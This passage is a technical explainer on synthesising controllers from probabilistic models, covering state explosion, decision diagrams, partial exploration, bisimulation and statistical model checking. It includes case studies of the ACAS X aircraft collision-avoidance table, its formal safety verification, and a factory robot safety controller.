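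This growth is doubly exponential, and Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis can require it. A faster algorithm would not help with the packages, because every correct controller is this large when written as a table of states. For an MDP, the program also builds the product of the model and the automaton, which multiplies their numbers of states.

Most specifications that engineers write are much easier than the worst case, but older tools struggled even with ordinary ones. The QComp report states that, about ten years earlier, PRISM translated one fairness condition into an automaton with 4 states. Two such conditions together needed more than 10,000 states, and the translation of three did not finish within a week. Newer translations avoid much of this growth, and the report describes them as good enough for practical use, although the worst case has not changed.

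GR(1) avoids the double exponential by allowing only a few kinds of rule, none of which can refer to anything more than one step earlier. A GR(1) specification therefore cannot compare a query with a package from an hour ago unless the designer adds variables to record it. For 5-bit codes, that means 32 yes-or-no variables, one per code. These have 2³² possible settings, so the model needs a state for each of the same 4.3 billion records. GR(1) helps when the task needs little memory, such as a single variable that records whether the robot has visited the shelf.

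### Decision diagrams

No algorithm can avoid exponential growth for every model built from components. Practical methods therefore rely on structure that particular models happen to have. Decision diagrams rely on repetition. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time and reuses part of the chart wherever the remaining tests would give the same results.

For example, 40 shelves that can each be full or empty have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A list of those with an even number of full shelves would have half as many entries. A decision diagram can represent the same set with 79 tests, because after each shelf it only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd.

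The saving depends on the order of the tests. A diagram that checks whether a row of 20 shelves matches the row opposite stays small if it tests each shelf right after its counterpart, but if it tests the whole first row before the second, it has to distinguish about a million patterns. Even with a good order, value iteration may give almost every state a different value. The diagram then has little to reuse and can take more memory than a plain table.

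QComp 2023 compared the two kinds of storage on stochastic games, with one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a ten-minute limit. PRISM-games extends PRISM to such games, and TEMPEST similarly extends Storm and lists every state explicitly.

| Game | States | PRISM-games with diagrams | PRISM-games with lists | TEMPEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | 111 s | timed out | timed out |
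| investors | 14,569,251 | 63 s | out of memory | 171 s |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 4 s | 50 s | 101 s |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | timed out | timed out | 99 s |
| BigMec | 50,003 | 46 s | 290 s | 13 s |

PRISM-games with diagrams solved a game with 17 million states but failed on one with 75,000, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to solve.

These times cover building the game and computing the best probability, without a strict guarantee on the numerical error. The competition also ran tools that guarantee an error of at most one millionth. The largest game any of them solved had 4,058,751 states, and the tool PET solved it in 153 seconds. This smaller size is the relevant one for anyone who needs a proof.

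Decision diagrams have also not replaced explicit lists of states and transitions. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared file format for probabilistic models, reports that the tools now very often use explicit lists. According to the QComp report, PRISM's robust value iteration for interval MDPs also runs on them.

### Exploring only part of the model

If the five robots start near their docks and have short trips to make, a good controller will never bring them into most of the 10¹⁰ joint states. Partial exploration therefore starts from the initial state and adds only the states it reaches in simulated runs. It runs interval iteration on these states, giving every unexplored state a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and stops when the bounds at the initial state are close enough.

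The resulting bounds are valid even if the program has not explored most of the model, because they account for the chance of reaching an unexplored state. The controller, however, only covers the explored states, which may be a few thousand out of billions. If a worker picks up a robot and puts it down in an unexplored corner, the program has to start again from there.

Partial exploration does not help when many states contribute to the answer. In QComp 2023, PET used it to compute long-run average rewards and was slower than Storm on every model except one, called mer. On mer, which has 119,305 states, PET took 41.5 seconds, Storm took slightly longer, and a third tool took 40 minutes. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took 5 seconds.

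RAGTIMER, another tool in the competition, explores part of a chemical system to find a lower bound on the probability of a rare event. For a system with two reactions, it returned 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, against a true value of 3.06 × 10⁻⁷. For a system with six reactions and cyclic behaviour, it returned 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, against a true value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The second bound is correct but useless, because the explored part contained almost none of the runs that lead to the event.

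### Merging equivalent states

If the five robots are identical and have the same task, swapping two of them makes no difference to the task, so the program needs to record only how many robots are at each position. This symmetry reduction lowers the number of states from 10 billion to about 92 million. Five robots can be rearranged in only 120 ways, so the reduction can never exceed a factor of 120. Adding one robot multiplies the original number of states by 100.

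Symmetry also depends on the specification. In the orchard game, four trees with up to four pieces of fruit each have 625 combinations. If the players only want to win, the kinds of fruit are interchangeable, and 70 combinations are enough. If they want to know their chance of picking all the cherries, the cherry tree has to be tracked separately, which takes 175. Similarly, robots with different destinations are not interchangeable.

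Bisimulation reduction finds equivalent states without anyone having to identify a symmetry. The program first groups states with the same labels. It then splits any group whose states have different options for moving between groups, and repeats this until no more splits are needed. Each final group becomes one state of a smaller model, which gives the same answers as the original.

*UMB* reports a 2026 example in which Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin, reduced it from 11,475 to 7,551 states and saved it, all in under 3 seconds. Another tool, mcsta, then checked it in 13 seconds using an algorithm that Storm does not have. Storm's own algorithm had not finished after 2 minutes. The reduction removed only about a third of the states, so the choice of algorithm probably mattered more.

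Exact bisimulation merges states only if their probabilities are exactly equal. Two corridors with a collision probability of 0.05 can share a state, but not if measurements give 0.050 and 0.051. More careful measurement can therefore make the model harder to analyse. Bisimulation is most useful when the probabilities are set by design, as with a protocol's coin flips.

### Assumptions and guarantees

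Suppose each of the five robots has its own lanes, and the lanes meet at a single crossing. A dispatcher gives permission to enter the crossing to one robot at a time. An engineer can prove that each robot enters only with permission and keeps the permission until it has left, assuming the dispatcher follows its rule. A separate proof shows that the dispatcher never gives permission to two robots at once, assuming the robots report correctly. Together, these proofs rule out a collision at the crossing. They use a separate model for each robot, with about 200 states (100 positions, with or without permission), and one for the dispatcher, with six states, so no program has to build the joint model.

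Assume-guarantee reasoning checks each part of a system separately, using assumptions about the other parts. It relies on the parts interacting only in a limited way, and works poorly when they interact closely. If the best route for each robot in a group depends on the exact positions of the others, the assumptions have to describe those positions, and the saving in computation disappears. Somebody also has to find suitable assumptions, which often takes as much skill as writing the model. The designers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, also split their problem into smaller ones.

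Two robots can each rely on the other having followed a safety rule so far. This circular reasoning works because neither robot can be the first to break the rule. It does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. If two robots meet in a narrow lane, each may satisfy "if the other eventually moves, I will eventually move" while both stand still forever.

Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as robots are added. If each robot avoids accidents with probability at least 0.99, the chance that a group of five has no accidents is at least 0.95, whether or not their accidents are related. With 20 robots, that guarantee falls to 0.80. The true probability may be much higher, but proving it would require information about how the robots' accidents are related.

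A warehouse of separate halls joined by doors has a different structure, because the robot is in only one hall at a time. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) is about models built from parts in this way. The best way through a hall depends on what lies behind each of its doors, so a program that analyses the hall alone cannot pick one controller. It can instead compute a Pareto curve, which gives the best achievable trade-offs between the probabilities of leaving by each door, and reuse the curve for every identical hall. This works best when each hall has few doors, because every door adds a dimension to the trade-off.

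### Simulation instead of a full model

Statistical model checking needs to store only the current state of each simulated run. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the model has three states or 10¹⁰. The method requires a simulator that can generate independent runs quickly.

Simulation also needs a controller, so it does not by itself solve a synthesis problem. One approach is to pick many controllers at random, simulate each one and keep the best. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) applies this approach to several objectives at once. Sampling works when good controllers are common. If success requires the right choice between two actions in each of 20 states, only about one random controller in a million will succeed.

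Rare events are the other main problem. Specialised tools make them more frequent in the simulation and correct the estimate afterwards. QComp 2023 included a system of three queues, in which the second overflows within a time limit with probability 9.0 × 10⁻⁸. After 30 minutes, two tools estimated 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. A third, DFTRES, estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, and its 95% confidence interval was far from the true value. On a related question about the same queues, DFTRES gave a good estimate, by far the most precise of the three. A user who ran only DFTRES would have had no obvious sign that its first estimate was too low by a factor of seven.

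### How small is "small"?

Whether synthesis works only for small models, as people often say, depends on what they count when they measure size and what they want from the computation.

| Model | States | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav game | 17,052,941 | best probability, no proven error bound | 111 s |
| investors game | 4,058,751 | best probability to within one millionth | 153 s |
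| Search drone | 403,298 | controller | 1.2 s |
| Satellite docking | 158,125 | controller with a robust guarantee | about 70 min |

The times come from different computers and problems, so they give only a rough picture. For continuous systems, even a rough comparison between tools has been difficult. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduced simplified benchmarks partly because some tools had not been directly comparable.

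The satellite model has the fewest states in the table but took by far the longest. It has over 2,000 transitions per state, and an explicit list has to store all of them. A model with only a few transitions per state can have many more states and still fit in memory. A decision diagram can represent trillions of states if the model has enough repetition, but a program may still be unable to compute a controller for a model it can store.

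Tools regularly handle models with millions of states, but these models are small in how much of the world they contain. Twenty-four yes-or-no variables produce about 17 million states, as do four robots on a floor with 64 positions.

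## ACAS X: an aircraft collision-avoidance controller computed from a model

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its instructions come mainly from a table that specialists computed from a Markov decision process (MDP). A separate team later tried to prove that the table was safe.

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which all large transport aircraft must carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by radar, projects their paths forward in straight lines, and applies rules that engineers wrote by hand over decades. These rules are hard to revise because they interact in complicated ways. In research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed computing the rules instead (*Robust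 Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Project Report ATC-371, 2011). They argued that people find it much easier to describe how aircraft behave and which outcomes are bad than to write rules that work in every encounter.

### Two aircraft in five variables

ACAS X is meant to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simplest model in ATC-371 assumes that the aircraft approach each other head-on at a constant speed and describes their situation with five variables.

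| Variable | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 ft | 21 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Vertical speed of the other aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min | 21 |
| Time until the aircraft meet horizontally | 0 to 40 s | 41 |
| Current advisory and the pilot's response to it | a list of cases | 23 |

Multiplying these numbers gives about 8.7 million states. Once per second, the controller chooses either an advisory or no advisory. The first advisory is to climb or descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute. Later advisories can increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

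An aircraft without an advisory accelerates up or down at random, typically by about 3 feet per second squared. The program represents this with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates with probability 1/3, and each of the other four cases, in which one aircraft accelerates up or down, has probability 1/6. The next state usually falls between grid points, so the program divides its probability among the surrounding points, giving more to nearer ones. Unlike the abstractions of Badings and colleagues, this grid is only an approximation, so the values in the table are estimates rather than proven bounds.

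The specification is a list of penalties: 1 for a near-collision, 0.01 for a first alert, 0.009 for a strengthened advisory and 0.01 for a reversal. Each second without an advisory earns a reward of 0.0001. One near-collision is penalized as much as 100 first alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily, but some penalty for alerts is necessary. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) reports that repeated false alerts erode pilots' trust, and that crews have responded by switching to modes that disable the advisories.

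Value iteration took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table with the expected cost of each available advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the costs at the grid points around the current state, interpolates between them and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for advising a descent, 0.013 for issuing no advisory and 0.020 for advising a climb, so the system issued a descend advisory.

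The finished table never issues a first advisory in the last five seconds before the aircraft meet. The model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty without preventing a collision. A real pilot might respond sooner. The algorithm had found the best controller for the model, and a human had to look at plots of the table to see why it behaved this way.

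In a million simulated head-on encounters, the computed table allowed 3 near-collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS. It also alerted in 31% fewer encounters. These simulations used the same model of aircraft motion as the optimisation, which favours the table. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they designed the encounters to stress the logic, not to estimate its performance in real airspace.

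### Splitting off the horizontal motion

Real aircraft turn and can meet at any angle, so describing their horizontal motion takes three more variables: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed and the direction of their relative motion. On the grid in ATC-371, these three variables have about 730,000 combinations, and the height, vertical speeds and advisory have about 213,000. A table covering both sets together would have roughly 155 billion states and take up more than a terabyte.

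Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos instead solved two smaller problems. The controlled part contains the vertical variables, which the advisories affect. For every number of seconds k up to 39, the program computes J_k(c, a), the expected cost of advisory a in vertical state c if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly k seconds. The uncontrolled part contains the horizontal variables. For each horizontal state u, the program computes D_k(u), the probability that the aircraft come that close in exactly k seconds. It works backwards from states in which they are already within 500 feet:

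D_k(u) = Σ P(u, u′) · D_{k−1}(u′)

The system combines the two tables during the flight:

J(c, u, a) = Σ D_k(u) · J_k(c, a)

For example, if the aircraft are equally likely to meet in 10 or 20 seconds, and a descent has a cost of 0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, its expected cost is 0.03. The sum also includes a final term for encounters in which the aircraft do not come that close within the 39 seconds. The two tables together need about 500 megabytes.

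This split relies on three assumptions. The advisories must not influence the horizontal motion, which holds as long as a pilot told to climb does not also turn. Until the encounter ends, the costs must depend only on the vertical state and the advisory. The encounter must end as soon as the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, at which point it counts as a near-collision if they are also within 100 feet vertically. Even then, the result is only approximately optimal, because each J_k is computed for a controller that is given the exact time remaining.

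The last assumption causes trouble when two aircraft fly almost parallel. They can stay within 500 feet of each other for many seconds, so they may be safely separated in height when this period starts and collide before it ends. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos noticed this and added five more one-second steps at the end of the vertical model.

ATC-371 mentions neural networks and decision trees as other ways of representing a controller, but both of its tables are still grids.

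### Pilots and sensors

In the first pilot model, which was very simple, the pilot responds to an initial advisory after exactly 5 seconds, accelerating at g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. For later advisories, the delay is 3 seconds and the acceleration is g/3. Radar recordings show that real pilots' delays and accelerations vary a good deal.

ATC-371 therefore adds two models with random delays. In both, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory does so with probability 1/6 each second, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. For a later advisory the probability is 1/4. The models differ in what the pilot does before reacting to a changed advisory. In the 13-state model the pilot follows no advisory, while in the 49-state model the pilot keeps following the old one. Following the old advisory is more dangerous when the advisory changes from descend to climb,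 so the table computed from the 49-state model reverses advisories in more situations.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested tables computed from all three pilot models against all three kinds of simulated pilot. The table built for the perfectly punctual pilot led to more near-collisions with the other kinds of pilot. Results for the tables built for random delays depended less on the kind of pilot. None of the models includes a pilot who does the opposite of the advisory.

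The sensors add further uncertainty. The sensor model in ATC-371 has typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in direction, and it receives the other aircraft's height in steps of 25 feet. This makes the problem a POMDP, which would be far too large to solve exactly, so the system keeps a belief about where the other aircraft is and whether its own pilot is responding, and averages the table's costs over this belief. This approximation treats the current uncertainty correctly but assumes it will disappear a second later. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to work well because the choice of advisory has little effect on how much the system learns about the other aircraft.

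In a test of a million encounters generated from a model of recorded radar data, the complete system, with noisy sensors, had a near-collision rate of 0.0070%, compared with 0.0143% for TCAS. It alerted in 20% of encounters, compared with 50% for TCAS, but strengthened its advisories in 11%, compared with about 1% for TCAS.

### Testing the table in the wrong model

ATC-371 also tests what happens when the model used to compute the table is wrong. These experiments used the simple head-on table with perfect sensors and a rough estimate of the time until the aircraft meet. In one series, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a table for random accelerations of 8 feet per second squared and then varied the accelerations in the simulation from 0 to 15. In another, they kept the simulation at 8 and varied the value used to compute the table. Performance was close to its best when the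 two values matched and became somewhat worse as the difference between them grew, but the computed tables still did better than TCAS overall.

Changing one number is a mild model error, because the simulated aircraft still move as the table's designers assumed. The harder test used the encounter model built from nine months of radar data. The model draws starting conditions from a joint distribution over 16 variables, including aircraft type and airspace class, and varies the aircraft's turns and vertical speeds in patterns taken from the recordings.

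The researchers also computed tables with robust dynamic programming. They used three versions of the model, with accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. For each state and advisory, the update used the version that gave the highest cost.

| Logic | Cost of an alert | Near-collisions | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 1.13% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.088% | 93.2% |
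| Robust dynamic programming | 0.01 | 0.030% | 96.3% |
| Robust dynamic programming | 0.10 | 0.29% | 83.1% |

The ordinary table had about 13 times fewer near-collisions than TCAS, with almost the same number of alerts. Robust dynamic programming reduced near-collisions by another two thirds, with a few more alerts. When the penalty for alerting was raised, the robust table had both fewer near-collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe this last reduction in near-collisions as tenfold, but their own figures give a factor of about four.

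The percentages are useful mainly for comparisons within a single experiment, not as estimates of real accident risk. TCAS with perfect sensors had a near-collision rate of 1.13% in this experiment and 0.015% in the later one on the same radar-based model, so the two must have used different mixes of encounters. The table's good performance on the radar-based model is encouraging, but it is evidence from testing and not a robust guarantee, because the uncertainty set contained three noise levels in the simple model and did not include the radar-based model.

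Having an MDP still made some of the checking much easier. A program could use policy evaluation to compute the probability of a near-collision for all 8.7 million starting states in eight seconds, including when the aircraft moved differently from the motion the table was built for. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos estimate that simulation would take 17 years, even at one minute per state.

### Proving when an advisory is safe

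The FAA developed this approach into ACAS X, which got an independent verification team in 2013. The team had no precise specification to verify it against. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that the informal goal was to improve on TCAS's safety and the way it alerts pilots. The team also could not prove that near-collisions never happen, because no advisory can separate two aircraft that are already too close.

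In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore asked a narrower question: in which situations is a given advisory certain to prevent a near-collision if the pilot follows it? They called these situations the advisory's safe region.

Their model is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion, described by differential equations, with discrete decisions such as issuing an advisory. It has no probabilities. It assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, the pilot's aircraft does not turn, and the sensors are perfect. The pilot starts to follow a first advisory within 5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4. For strengthened or reversed advisories, the limits are 3 seconds and g/3. Before responding, the pilot may accelerate upwards or downwards at up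 to g/3.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at g/4, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach this rate and gains 39 feet. After about 5.6 seconds, it has climbed 100 feet. The advisory is therefore safe if the pilot responds at once and the two aircraft take longer than this to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

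A three-second delay raises this to about 17 seconds, rather than 8.6, because the model allows for the worst the pilot could do during the delay, which is to dive at g/3. The aircraft then has to stop its descent and recover the lost height before it can get 100 feet above its starting point.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote two formulas for the safe region. The first requires the aircraft to stay far enough apart at every future moment. Its meaning is obvious, which makes it convenient for proofs, but checking it directly would involve infinitely many moments. The second divides the region's boundary into pieces of parabolas and straight lines, so a program can check any situation with simple arithmetic. They proved that the two formulas are equivalent using the theorem prover KeYmaera.

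The main theorem is that no near-collision occurs if every advisory is safe when the system issues it. The system may issue any number of advisories in succession, and it may always keep the current one, so it always has a permitted choice. The theorem does not depend on the numbers in the ACAS X table, so the team could use the same safe regions to check every version of the system, or a different system.

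### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The comparison covered run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary crewed aircraft. It still had two sub-tables. The first had 698,819 points, the product of 101 distances, 37 relative speeds and 187 angles. The second had 38,053,125 points, the product of 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences, 33 advisory states and a further factor of 41, presumably the seconds remaining, as in the original model. Together they described 648,591,384,375 situations. A program checked all of them, once for a pilot who responds immediately and once for a pilot who takes three seconds.

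With the three-second delay, 97.7% of the situations were "safe or unresolvable", meaning that either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory would have been. Jeannin and colleagues do not report the two groups separately, so the share they proved safe is at most 97.7%. In the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion situations, the table's advisory was not provably safe although a safe alternative existed. Without a delay, this share was 2.4%.

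In one of these counterexamples, the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both continued, they would pass through the same height after 12 seconds and be more than 700 feet apart vertically by the time they came within 500 feet horizontally. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who immediately obeys it levels off about 150 feet higher, and roughly 20 seconds later the other aircraft, still descending, passes within 67 feet vertically.

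The team examined the table and found that a major cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet horizontally. The developers then began to improve the part of the system that makes this estimate. Jeannin and colleagues say that discussing other counterexamples with the designers also led to improvements, but they do not list them.

Many of the 15.2 billion counterexamples arise because the verifiers' model is strict. The comparison counts an advisory as unsafe if following it forever could lead to a near-collision, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a second later, and in many of the counterexamples it would have done so. Other counterexamples require the pilot to behave badly during the delay, for example by climbing harder for three seconds after being told not to climb.

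Jeannin and colleagues expect the most false alarms when the system issues no advisory. In their model, the pilot may then accelerate at g/3 in the wrong direction for one second before the next advisory and throughout the delay that follows. In one such case, two aircraft are closing at 2,350 feet per second while one climbs at 10,000 feet per minute. This situation is possible, but a designer might reasonably give it less attention than the failed level-off.

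In other ways the comparison was too lenient. It assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that never manoeuvres, and it used delays of zero and three seconds, although the pilot model allows up to five seconds for a first advisory. It also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, such as those near the ground.

The program checked only the grid points, but the advisory between two points can differ from the advisory at either one. Suppose climbing costs 0 at one grid point and 4 at the next, descending costs 4 and 0, and levelling off costs 1 at both. The system advises climbing at the first point and descending at the second. Halfway between them, climbing and descending both cost 2 and levelling off still costs 1, so the system advises levelling off, an advisory that a check of the two points would never test.

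Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself. The developers could add a very large penalty for unsafe advisories before computing the table, add such a penalty during flight, or check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking the final advisory gives the strongest guarantee, as long as the hybrid model's assumptions hold, but it requires an extra component.

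### When both aircraft have ACAS X

Kouskoulas and colleagues report that these earlier analyses found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions of ACAS X. All of them involved aircraft flying in straight lines, the simplest case, and the usual simulations and tests had missed them. This number is hard to compare with the 15.2 billion counterexamples in run 13 because the versions, and possibly the criteria, were different. A test of a few million encounters can cover only a tiny fraction of 649 billion situations.

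The 2015 proof could not handle an aircraft that turns, or an intruder that changes its vertical speed because it is also equipped with ACAS X. Kouskoulas and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their method finds the periods during which the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It then computes the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment under its sequence of advisories. The encounter is safe if the two altitude ranges stay at least 100 feet apart throughout those periods. They proved this method correct in Coq, another proof assistant.

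They applied it to 589,560 situations in which both aircraft have a prototype of ACAS X and coordinate their advisories. The pilots respond after 5 seconds to a first advisory and after 3 seconds to later ones, and the aircraft do not turn. This time an advisory also counted as acceptable if a later one could still make the encounter safe. The program found 29,295 counterexamples, or about 5%. Kouskoulas and colleagues then ran these through a simulation of the complete system, without random accelerations, and 3,301 of them, about one in nine, ended in a near-collision. So even with the less strict criterion, most counterexamples did not lead to a near-collision when the aircraft flew as expected, though they may still be dangerous if a pilot does something else.

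All 3,301 cases had a horizontal closing speed of only 10 to 200 feet per second. In one case, two aircraft were descending on nearly parallel paths, the lower one at 2,500 feet per minute and the upper one at 8,500. ACAS X advised the lower aircraft not to descend and the upper one to maintain its vertical speed, which led to a near-collision after 12 seconds. It could have kept them apart by advising the lower aircraft to continue its descent and the upper one not to descend.

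Kouskoulas and colleagues trace the problem to the system's assumptions about how long two aircraft can stay close horizontally. At 100 feet per second, crossing the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone can take 10 seconds. This looks like the same weakness Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had tried to fix with five extra steps. If so, the simplification that made the table small enough to compute also caused its most dangerous errors. In 2017, the developers were working on a correction for the final version.

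### The effort behind the proofs

The first comparison of a complete table with the safe regions took nearly a month to set up and run on a computer cluster. It revealed so many unsafe cases that the team struggled to describe them. Some were never going to be fixed, so proving the whole system safe became impossible. Kouskoulas and colleagues then focused on proving particular situations safe or unsafe and on describing the design's trade-offs.

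The proofs also needed a lot of human guidance. When the team moved from KeYmaera to Coq, they had to prove basic facts about vertical motion from scratch. Coq had better support for automating proofs, but it lacked KeYmaera's built-in rules for hybrid systems.

One part of the original proof took more than 200 tactics, according to Prebet and Platzer (2026) in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*. Tactics are commands that each make the prover carry out part of a proof, so their number is a rough measure of the work. Jeannin and colleagues had proved the main theorem for the version of the safe-region formula that covers every future moment, but they needed it for the version that a program can check. The two versions are equivalent only under some simple conditions, such as certain constants not being negative. KeYmaera's rule for swapping equivalent formulas did not allow such conditions, so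 the proof had to be carried over by hand.

Prebet and Platzer developed a way to replace one part of a hybrid system and prove only that the change is valid at that point. The prover then transfers the rest of the proof automatically. The same step took 16 tactics with this method. The saving applies to changing a model already proved safe. People still had to find the safe regions, prove the original theorem and show that the two formulas agree.

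### Current status

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. The standards body RTCA has since published minimum performance standards for ACAS Xa and a companion version, Xo. In 2022, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL published a validation report on a proposed change to Xa. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) lists both documents. But *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility*, from January 2026, still describes TCAS as the system in use in commercial aviation and ACAS X as the next generation. It also names versions for uncrewed aircraft (Xu) and rotorcraft (Xr). The comparison of 649 billion situations covered only run 13 of Xa. Kouskoulas and colleagues call run 15 the final version.

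The monitor tracks the money of an imaginary bettor who starts with one unit and bets on each outcome. The payoffs must be fair, meaning the bettor can't expect to gain under any probabilities in the uncertainty set. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α, which is 20 units for α = 0.05. The probability of ever raising a false alarm, meaning an alarm when the model is right, is at most α.

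In the short corridor, a fair bet could multiply the money by 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67, after a collision and by 0.90/0.94, or about 0.96, after a safe trip. This bet grows the money fastest if the true collision probability is 0.10, but the money still takes about 250 trips at shift change to reach 20 units, and by then the robot will have had about 25 collisions. A human supervisor would surely have stepped in long before that. Such a monitor makes more sense for frequent, harmless events, like delays or wheel slip, that may give early warning of something worse.

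The monitor needs to record the time of day and take it into account when betting. If it bets the same way on every trip of the day, it has no advantage, because the average collision probability of 0.055 lies within the model's range. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with a robot on a line whose model gives every move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind raises the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. A robot that moves equally often in both directions succeeds 75% of the time overall, which is consistent with the model.

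## What experts must supply, and what happens when the model is wrong

Before a program could compute the ACAS X table, its designers had to choose five variables, assume that the pilot responds after exactly five seconds, and set a penalty for each alert. Every synthesis problem starts with decisions like these. The algorithm takes them as given, so if one is wrong, the proof is still valid for the model but may not hold for the real system.

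### The decisions behind a factory robot's controller

*Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety controller that researchers at the University of York developed with partners in Sheffield for a work cell at a British company. In the cell, a robot arm carries workpieces between a bench and a spot welder, and an operator exchanges them at the bench. A light barrier at the bench and a laser range finder in the cell detect the operator. The controller reads these sensors and can slow the robot, stop it or tell the operator to leave, and it restarts the work afterwards.

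The engineers first had to decide what counts as the state. They divided the operator's possible positions into four zones: in front of the bench, at the bench, inside the cell and close to the welder. The range finder reads far, near or close. Other variables record the robot's position, the workpiece, the current activity and which of six safety modes is active. No variable records the operator's speed. The engineers chose coarse variables to keep the model small.

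They also had to list the possible events. They took four hazards, including an operator standing close to the active welder, and three kinds of accident from an earlier safety analysis of the cell. They wrote rules for what the robot, the welder and the operator can do, and for how the controller may respond to each hazard.

The order of events was also a modelling decision. In an early version, the operator, the machines and the controller could all be ready to act in the same state, and the optimisation sometimes selected a productive step over a safety response. From some dangerous states, the resulting controllers had no chance of avoiding an accident. The later version gives the controller a turn after every event, which assumes that it always reacts in time. Its slowest response in simulation took about 40 milliseconds, so that assumption is probably reasonable for a person on foot.

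The probabilities were mostly guesses, because accident data for the application was generally unavailable and the pandemic kept the researchers out of the laboratory. They assumed a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the robot and welder are active, and a 5% chance that the range finder misses this. In the model, there is a 20% chance of an accident if the controller doesn't detect a hazard or reacts too late.

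The controller can't observe the operator's position directly, so for each hazard the engineers wrote one condition for the real situation and another for the sensor reading that should reveal it. For the welder hazard, the first is that the operator is at the welding spot, and the second is that the range finder reads "close". Using a single condition for both would have meant assuming a perfect sensor.

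Finally, they had to write the specification. It includes PCTL requirements, such as detecting a hazard within a certain number of steps, and scores for productivity, risk and nuisance to the operator, which the engineers estimated by hand. In one comparison, a controller that shut everything down at every hazard scored 37 for productivity and 0 for risk. The most productive controller scored 51 for productivity and 68 for risk, and the process without any controller scored 64 and 291. The algorithm can compute these trade-offs, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

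A tool called YAP turned the hand-written description of hazards and responses into the many detailed rules PRISM needs. The model had 322 states with one hazard and grew to at most 21,965 states and about 100,000 transitions as the researchers added more hazards. PRISM never took more than a minute to process the model, so computing power was not the main difficulty here.

The researchers also checked the model for mistakes before using it. They tested whether the process can finish a production cycle, whether it can get stuck halfway, and whether every hazard can occur. The last check is easy to overlook, but without it, a typing error could make it impossible for the operator to enter the cell in the model, and every controller would then satisfy every safety requirement about operators in the cell.

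The average probability of avoiding an accident from the model's dangerous states was 0.97 with a controller and 0.87 without one. From the worst state, it was 0.63 in both cases. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that their choice of controller depends more on how situations rank by danger than on exact numbers. That is a reasonable defence of the choice, but the 0.97 still rests on guesses. A company can't use this model to learn whether 3% or 10% of hazards will end in an accident.

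### Testing in a digital twin

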